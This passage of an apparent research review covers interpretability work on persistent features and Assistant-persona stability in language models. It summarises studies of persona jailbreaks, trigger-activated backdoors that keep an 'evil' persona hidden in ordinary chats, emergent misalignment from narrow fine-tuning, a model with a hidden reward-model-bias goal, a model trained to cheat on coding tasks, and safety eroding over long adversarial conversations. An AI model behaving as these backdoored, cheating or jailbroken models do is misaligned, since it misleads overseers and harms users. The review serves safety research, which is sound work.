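| expresses the emotion naturally | 0.713 |
| hides it behind a different emotion | 0.760 |
| talks about a neutral topic | 0.386 |
| tells a story whose characters feel something else | 0.760 |
| discusses other people | 0.826 |

The researchers concluded that the probe may have learned quirks of the training dialogues, although these figures alone suggest that the model represents a speaker's emotion even when the speaker does not show it. When they ran the probe on a large collection of natural documents, its activity was very low overall, and the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content.

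They therefore do not claim to have found a lasting emotional state. If a particular character has one, they think the model probably either represents it nonlinearly, which their probe could not read, or leaves it implicit in the keys and values of earlier tokens until attention retrieves it. They also acknowledge that their methods could have missed a constantly active representation.

The neutral-topic result is the most informative of the five because the researchers took existing neutral dialogues and generated only the preamble, so the speaker's words should contain no hint of the emotion. For the hidden emotions and the stories, a model wrote the preamble and the speaker's words together, and knowing the emotion could have influenced its wording. Without that possible clue, accuracy was about half as high but still nearly six times chance, so some information from the preamble probably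 reached the speaker's turns. That information may not have been present on every token, since a classifier can succeed when only some tokens carry it.

The failure on natural documents can also be read in two ways. A probe for unexpressed emotion should be active on passages that look unemotional, so the lack of visible emotion does not settle whether the probe works unless we know how the speaker felt. The very low activity is stronger evidence against the probe.

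The researchers concluded that the vectors from the hidden-emotion dialogues represent deflecting an emotion rather than having one. They had computed each vector by averaging activations over dialogues with the same concealed emotion, so these vectors were a second candidate that might have represented private feelings. In natural text, the vector for concealed anger was active where people said things like "I am not angry". Steering a grieving character with the vector for concealed sadness made him insist that he was fine. The vectors had little or no effect on blackmail.

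### Why held-back data is not enough

Held-out examples from the same source as the training data have the same stylistic patterns. Suppose the model writing the dialogues gives angry speakers short sentences. A classifier that learns to associate short sentences with anger will pass a test on held-out dialogues, because the same model wrote them, but on web pages it will label recipes and instruction manuals as angry. Good accuracy on held-out data of the same kind shows that a pattern recurs in that data, which is much weaker than showing that the model has a persistent feature.

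*World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows how well vocabulary alone can indicate a story's emotion. It repeated the story procedure with static word vectors, which give a word the same vector in every context, and averaged them over each story. A classifier could also identify emotions from these averages, including on new topics and in stories that never named the emotion. The original stories were not public, so this tests the procedure rather than Claude's activations on the same text.

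Vocabulary cannot explain all the results from Claude. The "terrified" vector was more active in late layers when a user reported taking 8,000 mg of a painkiller than when the user reported 1,000 mg, although only one digit differed. A test based on word vectors cannot explain the steering results either. This evidence supports the claim that the model represents emotion concepts, but not the claim that it keeps any of them active.

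Two studies of smaller models examined what happens to information about a user's emotion during the reply. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) trained probes on replies by Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B and tested them up to 400 tokens in. The user's original emotion became harder to detect as the reply went on, with anger and fear remaining detectable longest. A sympathetic reply contains clues to what the user felt, so the probes may have detected the reply's tone instead of a stored state. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) found that Llama 3.2 3B, while writing its reply, gave emotional words in the user's message 1.89 times as much attention per token as the other words. This is consistent with the model retrieving information from those words, but the amount of attention does not show what it retrieved or whether the reply depended on it.

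### Separating slow features from fast ones

An ordinary SAE reads each token separately, so it has no reason to prefer a latent that lasts. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that this amounts to assuming that the concepts at one token are independent of those at the next. In language models, they found, the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in an activation. Their alternative divides each activation in two:

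activation = part predictable from earlier tokens + new part

An attention module learns the predictable part of the activations, and an SAE describes the rest. The researchers also separated the activations of Gemma 2 2B into slowly and quickly changing components. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the predictable part scored 0.75 with the slow component. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.35 to 0.37 with the slow component and 0.54 with the fast one. A lasting state could therefore be present in the activations but show up only weakly in an ordinary SAE.

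In stories, the predictable part grouped tokens by event. Before making this comparison, Lubana and colleagues subtracted the average code to remove whatever the tokens had in common, which would also remove a perfectly constant feature. The method can detect information that persists through a scene, but nobody has yet shown that it can detect information that persists across every chat.

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* reserves 20% of the dictionary for high-level latents, which it trains to stay similar from one token to the next. Training also rewards these latents for differing between texts, since otherwise they could stay similar by never changing. This second condition discourages always-on features, because a latent that represents being the Assistant should activate the same way in two unrelated chats.

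When the researchers joined unrelated passages into one text, the high-level latents generally switched at the boundaries. A few stayed active into later passages, which may mean the model was retaining earlier context.

They also applied the method to a safety dataset in which people had chosen the better of two replies. Comparing average activity on the chosen and rejected replies revealed latents for crime, violence and physical intimacy. It also revealed latents for formal language and quotations, which seemed to reflect that rejected replies were often longer. The safety-relevant latents concerned harmful subjects, not a tendency to refuse requests about them.

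In the SAE that Luo and colleagues built, each latent keeps a running state, and a learned *λ* sets how slowly it fades:

state = *λ* × previous state + (1 − *λ*) × new activity

An earlier contribution falls by half after one token when *λ* = 0.5, and after about 69 tokens when *λ* = 0.99. The slowest latents were active more often than expected on punctuation and conjunctions, and together they predicted a text's current subject nearly as well as latents chosen using subject labels. The slowest latents were also harder to describe from the examples that activated them most, so the usual way of labeling latents may work worst for the slowest ones.

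Luo and colleagues tested prompt-injection detection on records of an AI agent that had read a hostile instruction but had not carried it out, so its actions could not reveal the attack. A second model, Gemma 2 2B, read the records. They trained a probe at the end of the suspicious passage and applied it unchanged up to 350 tokens later. Fast latents and ordinary SAEs detected the injection best at first, but their accuracy fell towards chance, while the slow latents kept more of the signal.

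Part of this persistence comes from the tool, because its running state would retain a trace of an injection for a while even if the model's own activations no longer did. The researchers think renewed activity in the model also contributes. Steering with the slow latents' directions changed the second model's answer when they asked it whether an injection had occurred. This shows that the second model can use such directions, but not what the original agent retained.

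These methods recover some lasting safety-relevant information, such as a harmful subject or signs of an attack. None of the three studies reports a slow feature for being the Assistant, readiness to refuse, or honesty.

### From emotions to identity, refusal and honesty

Sofroniew and colleagues did not test any of those three traits, and the emotion result transfers least well to identity. An emotion matters only at some moments, but who is speaking could matter for every word of a reply, so a model that represents only what is relevant at the current token might still have an identity feature active throughout. The reward-model-bias features were active in all 100 test chats, which shows that the format of a chat can activate a feature whatever the topic.

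Existing measurements do not show whether the Assistant persona is present on every token. An average projection of 3 on the Assistant Axis over a whole reply could mean 3 on every token, or 30 on one token in ten and 0 on the rest. Likewise, the drift observed in long conversations could mean that the persona is a weaker state or that the model retrieves it less often.

Refusal fits the local pattern better, since harmful content triggers it. Once Claude 3.5 Haiku had spelled out the disguised name of the weapon, its context contained everything it needed to refuse, but at first it kept answering. Having the information available to attention is therefore not enough if the model does not retrieve it in time.

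The warning about probes is the main lesson that carries over to honesty, since several lie detectors failed in the same way. But the failure to find a lasting emotion is not evidence against a lasting honest disposition, because the emotion vectors apply to any speaker, while developers train honesty into the Assistant in particular. That training could leave a feature that stays active, information stored at the format tokens, or only a change in the weights.

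An experiment could help to show whether the model retrieves the trait from the system prompt and format tokens or the weights rebuild it at each token without them. Researchers could block the reply's tokens from attending to those tokens, then measure both the candidate feature and the behavior. Both should weaken in the first case and persist in the second. Blocking attention to an equal number of unrelated tokens would show how much of any change comes from blocking attention in general.

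## Whether a steadier persona goes with safer behavior

If a steady persona makes a model safer, measuring the persona in one situation should help to predict what the model does in another. A fair test would measure the feature on unrelated input, such as a chat about soup, and the behavior on later, different input, such as a harmful request. The measurement must also add to what the prompt reveals, because nobody needs activations to guess that a model told to play a criminal is more likely to help with a crime:

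gain from the feature = variance explained by prompt and feature − variance explained by prompt alone

In a hypothetical example, the prompt explains 60% of the variance in harmful answers and the feature explains 25%. If the two together still explain 60%, the feature explains nothing beyond what the prompt already does.

Strength and steadiness also differ, since a high average projection can still vary widely. Nearly all the available evidence concerns strength.

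### The Assistant Axis and harmful answers

Lu and colleagues came closest to such a test, in the three models for which they had built the Assistant Axis. They combined 275 role prompts with ten questions unrelated to the role or to the later harmful request, giving 2,750 first turns. For each one, they averaged the projection onto the axis over the model's reply. They then continued the conversation with each of 440 harmful questions, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack, and used a judge model to count the harmful answers.

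The further the first reply lay from the Assistant, the more often harmful answers followed. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, and squaring it gives the share of variance explained:

0.39² ≈ 0.15 and 0.52² ≈ 0.27

The projection therefore leaves 73% to 85% of the variance unexplained. Sampling noise can account for little of that, because each harmful-answer rate is based on 440 answers and so has a standard error of at most √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 440), or about 2.4 percentage points.

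Some of the unexplained variance comes from the character of each role. An angel and a demon lie about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. The axis measures only that distance, not whether a character is good. Replies near the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful answers. A high projection is therefore fairly informative, but a low one could belong to an angel or a demon, and a single correlation doesn't separate the two cases.

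The larger problem is that the role prompt was still in the context when the harmful question was asked. A prompt to play a demon could both lower the first projection and cause the later harmful answers, even if the projection had no effect on those answers. Comparing first turns within one role would help, because all ten questions then share the same role prompt. Deleting the role prompt before the harmful question would be a stricter test, since any remaining effect would have to come through the model's first reply. The 2,750 first turns are also not fully independent, because they come from only 275 roles.

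### Moving the persona by force

Lu and colleagues changed the projection to test whether it matters. They used 1,100 jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt a persona likely to comply. These produced harmful replies in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for harmful questions asked without a persona. Steering the models towards the Assistant reduced the harmful replies considerably, as Yoo and colleagues also found in nine languages. Outright refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. More often the model still answered but gave different advice. When Llama played an eco-extremist, for example, it recommended boycotts and reports to regulators instead of sabotage.

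Steering pushes every activation, including those that were already typical of the Assistant. Activation capping changes only the activations that fall below a threshold *τ*:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(*h* · *v* − *τ*, 0)

*v* is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length one. If *v* = (1, 0), the threshold *τ* = 5 and the activation *h* = (3, 4), the projection is 3, which is 2 below the threshold. The minimum is therefore −2, and the formula adds 2 along the axis, giving (5, 4). If *h* = (7, 4) instead, the projection is 2 above the threshold, so the minimum is 0 and *h* stays the same.

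Lu and colleagues set the threshold *τ* at the 25th percentile of projections in a large set of default and role-played replies, which is close to the default Assistant's average. Capping a single layer had little effect, so they capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful replies to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall, and a few rose slightly.

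After a 60% fall, a jailbreak that had worked 80% of the time would still work 32% of the time. The researchers also chose the threshold and layers by comparing scores on these same tests, so the benefit on new jailbreaks may be smaller. Capping also helped in a few long conversations where nobody was attacking the model. In one, the user believed they were uncovering a new kind of AI mind. Qwen without capping told them, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind", while Qwen with capping hedged and did not encourage the delusion.

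### Why a forced constant is not a natural one

Capping reduced harmful replies, but this doesn't show that a steady persona is enough to make a model safe. Capping makes the persona steadier by removing the lowest projections, but it also makes the persona stronger by raising the average. Steering reduced harmful replies too, and at the layer where it acts it makes the persona stronger but no steadier, because it adds the same amount to every token. The increase in strength alone could therefore explain both results.

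To test steadiness, researchers could shrink the variation and leave the average *m* where it is:

*h*′ = *h* − ½(*h* · *v* − *m*)*v*

With *m* = 5, projections of 3 and 7 become 4 and 6. If this change made harmful replies rarer, steadiness would be part of the reason.

Capping is also a poor model of an always-on feature because it does nothing until the projection drops too low, which makes it more like a safeguard triggered by drift. And a feature that training has made constant need not be a good one. The reward-model-bias features, for example, were active in all 100 test chats. The effect of forcing a known, helpful direction to stay high is therefore weak evidence about the features a model keeps constant by itself.

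In one experiment, a model drifted from the Assistant and behaved worse, but capping did not help. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained four copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles, reports and forum threads about the people who use AI. The documents described most users as helping others for one copy, exploiting others for another, pursuing legitimate goals of their own for a third, and simply getting a task done for the fourth. All four copies moved away from the original model's position along the Assistant Axis, and the copy trained on documents about exploitative users moved furthest.

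That copy also behaved worst. It attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models, and helped more with malicious requests than the original did. When five agents had to share a fish stock, replacing one ordinary agent with this copy caused the stock to collapse in all 15 simulations.

Drift along the axis would have identified the worst of the four copies. But when Kumar and colleagues applied the published cap for this model, the copy's beliefs about users did not change, and the amount of money it sent to other players in a trust game barely changed. The drift accompanied the new beliefs but did not cause them. A projection can therefore warn of a problem even when correcting the projection would not fix it.

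### Trait directions and further training

Researchers can also look for prediction in fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors for this purpose in 2025. A persona vector is a direction for a trait such as sycophancy, derived from a description of that trait. According to Lu and colleagues, this work showed that persona vectors can detect changes in behavior caused by fine-tuning.

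Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, used the same method on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B. They fine-tuned the models on answers to everyday questions about health, careers or car maintenance. In one version of the data, an openly evil character wrote the answers, and in another the answers were merely wrong. They measured how far fine-tuning had moved Qwen's activations along the evil direction. Larger shifts went with more evil behavior. The evil answers produced a large shift, while the wrong answers produced a smaller one and almost no evil behavior.

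The shift predicts bad behavior only in a limited sense, because the training causes the shift and a model that writes malicious text will have activations typical of such text. To be useful as a warning, the shift would have to appear during harmless replies, before anyone had seen the bad behavior.

Su and colleagues also built a case in which such a warning would fail. They trained models on 500 examples in which a trigger phrase preceded a malicious answer and 500 in which similar questions without the trigger got good answers. Without the trigger, the projection onto the evil direction and the behavior both stayed close to normal, and the evil versions of the two models refused 95% and 97% of harmful requests. With the trigger and a prompt suited to the evil character, they gave usable harmful help in 89% and 95% of cases.

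A researcher who recorded these models during a thousand ordinary chats would have found a steady and apparently harmless persona. That finding would have been accurate for those chats but would not have helped predict how the models behaved once the trigger appeared. Low variation across ordinary inputs can mean that a model has a stable character, or that the inputs never included the trigger phrase.

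### Persona features in broadly misaligned models

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject can change its behavior far outside that subject, an effect known as emergent misalignment. For example, after training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the internal change behind this effect.

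They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's pretraining data. Before and after fine-tuning, they recorded the latents' activations on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, then ranked the latents by how much their activation had increased. They steered with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that affected misalignment most.

One latent, called the toxic persona latent, is active in ordinary documents on quotations from morally questionable characters. The increase in its activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison, and activations recorded on a single prompt were enough to separate models in this way. Adding the latent made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

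In two cases the latent became more active but the main behavioral test found no misalignment. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the latent was already clearly more active, but the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose above zero only when the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The latent also became more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the main test but was more deceptive on others.

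The cheating model is better evidence that the latent can predict problems, because the latent indicated a problem that other tests confirmed in the same model. The models with 5% bad data did not go on to misbehave, so the latent indicated what more such data would do.

OpenAI's researchers had used the misalignment prompts to select the latent, so they were not measuring its activation on unrelated input. When they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona latent was still among the top 100. An auditor who didn't know what to look for would have had to interpret those 100 latents and guess which mattered.

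The change was also easy to undo. After a model had been trained on insecure code, further training on 120 examples of correct code reduced its misalignment to 0.1%. A persona can therefore influence a model's answers to many unrelated prompts and still be easy to change with further training.

### Replications in open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Training on subtly harmful advice made latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation more active and those for refusal, safety and the Assistant's identity less active. In Llama 3.1 8B, using steering to strengthen a latent for statements about the Assistant's role reduced misaligned answers from 22.92% to 1.67%. Strengthening the Assistant can thus counteract harmful training as well as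 jailbreaks, at least while the steering is on.

Two of their findings count against using activity as a measure of importance. The latents that shifted most during training did not have the largest effect when steered. How often a latent was active was also barely correlated with how much misalignment it could cause; the correlation was 0.17, which explains about 3% of the variance.

The second finding bears directly on whether persistent features are the influential ones, but it is weak evidence. It comes from 23 latents, so the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.26 to 0.54. The researchers had also already found that all 23 could cause misalignment, so a comparison that included latents with no effect might give a different result.

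Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether such a persona has to be available during training. Qwen2.5-14B read the same replies after a prompt describing the speaker as either reckless or careful. The differences in its activations gave a small set of directions, which were similar across four unrelated topics. Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. Broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference.

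The drawback was that the model also failed to learn the narrow behavior in the training data. Editing the weights after training did not work either. In the clearest case, about 97% of the removed structure re-formed within the directions the edit had cleared.

Before training, Nadaf also calculated how the first training step would change the model's preference for misaligned answers to each of 75 groups of prompts. The results predicted how the preferences had changed up to 375 steps later, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. But the calculation mostly identified prompts on which the preference changes easily in any training, including training on the same insecure code presented as teaching material. The models' written answers were no more misaligned after training on the insecure code than after training on the teaching version.

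### Prediction without looking inside

An internal measure should be compared with the simplest alternative, which is to extrapolate from the model's behavior in one domain to another. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) did this for five models from different families in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* They fine-tuned each model in many ways on unsafe or flattering answers in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often the same behavior appeared in others, such as home repairs.

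The two rates fell close to a straight line after a standard transformation, Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve:

Φ⁻¹(rate in the new domain) = *α* + *β* Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain)

With invented values of *α* = −1 and *β* = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would give them to about 16% of questions about home repairs. If the medical rate were 84%, the predicted rate for home repairs would be about 34%.

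The line explained at least 90% of the variance for all 14 pairs of domains in the main comparison. When the researchers fitted it to four models and predicted the fifth, it explained a median of 67% of the variance for unsafe answers and 94% for flattery. They used no internal features. A persona measure that predicts misbehavior in a new domain is therefore useful only if it improves on this line or gives a warning when a standard behavioral test finds nothing. The toxic persona latent gave such a warning in the model that cheated on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the main misalignment test.

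Mukherjee and colleagues also found that unsafe behavior spread less to other domains when they updated only the last three layers than when they updated only the first three. For medicine and home repairs, *β* was 0.37 for the last layers and 0.63 for the first. Flattery, however, spread about equally in both cases.

### A lasting direction does not resist change

Persona directions themselves seem to last. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted them at several points during the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B and found that directions from early in pretraining could still steer the finished chat model. However, the model's position along a lasting direction can still change, and the direction can make it easy for later training to give the model a different character. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes one way this can happen, in which fine-tuning in effect adds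 a constant vector along an existing persona direction.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests more directly whether a better starting point protects a model from harmful fine-tuning. It compared four models whose pretraining data differed in its content about AI systems. Before fine-tuning, some were much less misaligned than others, including one trained on extra text about well-behaved AI. All four became broadly misaligned after each of three kinds of harmful fine-tuning. The study measured behavior rather than the strength of a persona, but it shows that good behavior before fine-tuning was a poor predictor of resistance to it.

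### Long adversarial conversations

Persistence in one conversation is a separate matter from persistence through training, and here too a good start can mislead. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, had three open models talk to a user who kept pursuing one harmful goal. Another copy of the same model played the user. One goal was specialized medical advice that should come from a professional, and the other was dangerous information about weapons. A separate model, Llama Guard 4, judged whether each reply was safe:

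| Model and request | Safe at first reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The first reply did little to distinguish the models. All three started at 100% on the weapons request, and on the medical request Llama started highest but later fell below GPT-OSS. The user only had to persist and needed no special jailbreak technique.

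As the conversations went on, the judge rated more of the user's messages as safe but fewer of the assistant's replies, so the latest message doesn't seem to explain the decline. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier requests and partial concessions, which remain in the context, make further compliance more likely. They add that a user can pursue the harmful goal indirectly through messages that look harmless to the judge.

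The experiment did not measure activations, and nothing in it separates a weakening Assistant persona from other explanations. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that a model's representation of harmfulness changes during a long attack and often no longer matches what researchers see with single prompts. Harmfulness became easier to distinguish as the conversation went on, while successful attacks were associated with changes in representations related to refusal. So a model might keep its Assistant persona, recognize the harm and comply anyway. Even if the persona is responsible, measuring it only at the first turn could miss a change over the next fifty.

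The experiment used only two requests and three models. Each model faced a copy of itself playing the user, so more persuasive models faced more persuasive users, which makes comparisons between models unreliable. The decline within each model is still large enough to be convincing.

### The missing comparison across models

Lu and colleagues compared different states of the same model. To learn whether models with steadier personas are safer, researchers would have to compare many models, measuring how persistently a feature stays active in each model and how well that model resists attack. No published study appears to have done this.

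*ContextEcho* comes closest to testing whether a steadier persona goes with safer behavior. Ding and colleagues measured drift in 23 models after a long coding session. On their four-point scale, the models' average drift ranged from −0.15, slightly towards the Assistant, to 0.83 away from it. Neither a model's family nor its reasoning ability predicted the amount well. The models varied enough for a useful comparison, but the researchers judged drift from the models' replies and did not test whether models that drifted more also gave more harmful answers.

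Researchers could not compare raw projections across models, because each model has its own activation space. They might instead use the distance between a model's default replies and its role-played ones as the unit. Recording both the average projection and its variation over many harmless chats would then separate the persona's strength from its steadiness. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) leaves open whether a map of one model's persona vectors carries over to another model or survives fine-tuning, so researchers would also need to check their choice of directions in each model.

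With fewer models, a correlation has to be larger to be distinguishable from zero. At the usual 5% level, it has to exceed about 0.41 with 23 models and 0.99 with three. Models from one developer tend to share training data and methods, so the effective sample size is smaller than the number of models.

A test of whether steadier personas go with safer behavior should measure behavior both in long adversarial conversations and after harmful fine-tuning, since a model could withstand one and not the other. For fine-tuning, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recommends tracking internal measures throughout training and comparing them with those of models trained on matched harmless data. Without that control, a change that any fine-tuning causes could be mistaken for a sign of misalignment. The test would also have to account for each model's size and its refusal rate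 on single harmful requests, because steadier personas might just be more common in models with more safety training.

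## Whether always-on features guide behavior or only describe the model to itself

Steering a model along a persona direction changes its behavior, but this doesn't show how the model uses that representation when it isn't being steered. A chat model has to answer questions about itself, and it might keep a representation of being an AI assistant active mostly for that purpose.

### Two hypotheses

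Under the guidance hypothesis, a language model chooses its words by predicting what its character would do, so an always-active representation of that character affects everything the model does. Marks and colleagues argue for this most fully in their persona selection model. Pretraining has already taught the language model to simulate people with beliefs and goals, and nearly all post-training examples are dialogues whose replies a helpful, knowledgeable person could have written. The language model can probably fit those examples more easily by reusing its ability to simulate people than by learning to make decisions from scratch.

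This would also explain why training on a narrow task can change a model's behavior on unrelated ones. Someone who slips security flaws into code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on such code makes the simulated character more malicious in general. When the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, the same replies show only that the character is obedient, and the broad misbehavior does not appear.

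On the description hypothesis, the representation mainly supports descriptions of the model, and other circuits produce its behavior. Post-training rewards both correct answers about the model's identity and good conduct in tasks, but the same circuit need not produce both. Practiced skills may not use any explicit representation. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, point out that people often misdescribe how they reached a choice. Language models can do the same. For example, a model's account of how it added two numbers has little to do with how it got the sum.

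The hypotheses predict different results when researchers change the model:

| Change | Guidance hypothesis | Description hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| ablate the feature | conduct changes, even in tasks that never mention the model | only answers about the model change |
| steer with the feature | conduct and self-description change together | self-description changes, conduct stays the same |
| train only what the model tells about itself | conduct follows | conduct stays the same |
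| train only conduct | self-description follows | self-description stays the same and becomes wrong |

Steering and activation capping both changed how models answered harmful requests, as expected if always-on features guide behavior. But a persona direction may encode both a way of answering and a description of who is answering, and these experiments do not separate the two.

An experiment by Berglund and colleagues, which Marks and colleagues describe, is closer to training only the self-description. The training text stated in many ways that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model saw no examples of Pangolin doing this, but the description still changed its behavior, and it wrote in German when told to respond as Pangolin. However, the prompt named Pangolin, so the model may have recalled the description like any other fact, without a representation that was always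 active.

If the Assistant guides the model's predictions, it might influence even text that the user is supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip decides between two tasks. Heads meant a probability puzzle, which the Assistant likes, and tails meant a script for poisoning a water supply. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions that varied the tasks and the side of the coin assigned to each, it favored the task the Assistant prefers, while its base model typically gave each outcome about an even chance.

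Dumas suggests that the persona steers text outside its own turn. Marks and colleagues also consider that the underlying model may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, or learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer. The influence has limits. When given a request for a poem about cats without chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the request as part of a computer file, with no sign of the Assistant.

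Marks and colleagues also describe how a model could mislead people without simulating a liar. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to answer questions on that subject as a character whose knowledge ends in 2020, instead of one whose knowledge runs to 2025. That character doesn't know what happened, so a feature for the speaker's honesty could stay active while the model misleads the user.

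### The Jacobian lens

The usual tools for finding features can miss anything that stays constant, which makes a persistent self-model hard to study. The Jacobian lens avoids this problem in principle. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so.

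A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Here the input is the activation at one layer and token, and the outputs are the last-layer activations at that token and later ones. The researchers averaged these tables over many token positions in 1,000 prompts:

*J* = average of (change in last-layer activation ÷ small change in the earlier activation)

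They then multiply any activation *h* from that layer by *J* and convert the result into a probability for each token in the vocabulary:

token probabilities = softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*))

*W* is the model's own matrix for turning last-layer activations into token scores, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-ranked tokens are the words the activation tends to make the model write, now or later.

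Averaging across prompts removes effects that depend on one context. If a small push along a direction raises the score for "danger" by 0.6 in one prompt and 0.4 in another, the average effect is 0.5. If it raises the score by 0.5 in one and lowers it by 0.5 in the other, the average is zero.

A component with the same value in every chat contributes to the result, because the lens is applied to the whole activation without subtracting a comparison group. At the start of the Assistant's turn, the top words included "AI", "assistant", "bot" and "chat", whatever the prompt. This is fairly direct evidence of an always-on self-model, although it covers only one position in each chat.

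In the model trained to exploit reward-model biases, "reward" and "bias" were among the top 25 words even for neutral prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", which fits with the bias features being active in all 100 test chats. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden goal. Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, was impressed by this result but suspects that such training can make a model represent its narrow subject all the time, so results in ordinary models may be less clear.

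In a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, the result depended more on the prompt. Words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared in the lens on ordinary coding prompts but not on prompts unrelated to coding. Training on documents describing ways to cheat was enough to make these words appear, and the reinforcement learning that later taught the model to cheat made them more prominent. They were strongest when the researchers made the reply begin with "I", which suggests a link to the model's representation of itself.

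### What the model reasons with and what it does by habit

Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of an activation that a small number of these word directions can account for. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, describes tests that count against the J-space being a passive record of decisions made elsewhere, like a scoreboard. In one test, the researchers asked the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. When they replaced "spider" with "ant" in the J-space, the answer changed from 8 to 6. The model was therefore working out the number of legs from a representation it could also report.

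Habitual behavior can bypass the J-space. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to.

The description hypothesis predicts the same pattern for identity. If declining harmful requests has become as practiced as writing Spanish, editing the model's explicit representation of itself might change what it says about its principles without changing its refusals. Gurnee and colleagues worry that training could similarly turn misbehavior into a fixed circuit that the lens does not detect.

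A test inspired by Dehaene and Naccache's suggestions gave the opposite result. Claude read a passage that hinted at a concept, such as France, without naming it, and then had to name either that concept or another of the same kind. Ablating the "France" direction in the earlier layers of the J-space barely affected Claude's ability to name France, but when Claude had to name a different country, it failed to avoid "France" about five times as often. In those layers, the representation mattered more for controlling behavior than for reporting the concept.

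### The Assistant's reactions during the user's turn

To see what post-training adds, Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a post-trained Claude model and its base model. In one prompt, the user reports taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol and adds that all the pain is gone. The researchers read the activation at the word "is", before the user had asked anything:

| Dose | Base model | Post-trained model |
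|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mg | "pain", "now", "feels" | "safely", "safe", "maximum" |
| 8,000 mg | "pain", "now", "feels" | "unsafe", "dangerous", "WARNING" |

The base model represented what the user was describing, while the post-trained model already represented an assessment of the danger. In nine other prompts, the user mentioned a death in passing while asking for practical help. Words of sympathy ranked high in both models during the reply, but in the post-trained model they also ranked at or near the top while it was reading the user's message.

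Post-training may cause this because a base model has to predict the user's next word, while a chat model scored only on its replies can use the user's tokens to prepare its reply. If the model represents the Assistant's reactions during the user's turn, those reactions might also affect its predictions there, which would help explain the coin flip.

The base model gave similar replies without these early reactions, so they are not necessary for a suitable reply. The post-trained model may still rely on them. To find out, researchers would have to ablate them during the user's turn and check whether the reply changes.

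Dehaene and Naccache distinguish global availability, where many parts of a system can use a piece of information, from self-monitoring, where the system has information about itself. They think the base model has global availability but does not seem to monitor itself, and that post-training adds the Assistant's perspective. If so, flexible reasoning does not require a self-model. But once post-training has made information about the Assistant available to many computations, there is little reason to expect that only self-description will use it.

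They also doubt that Claude has a continuous sense of self, because it has no body and conversations do not change its weights. If so, an always-on self-model would be a description that the weights produce again in each conversation, with no memory of the previous one.

### Monitoring without acting

Gurnee and colleagues looked for signs that the post-trained model monitors the Assistant's behavior. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play 40 characters and also gave it 12 conversations in which the Assistant had gradually drifted out of character. At the token that opens the Assistant's turn, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high. These words did not rank high when Claude spoke as itself, and they never did in the base model. To mark a reply as a departure from the default, the model must keep some record of that default while playing another character.

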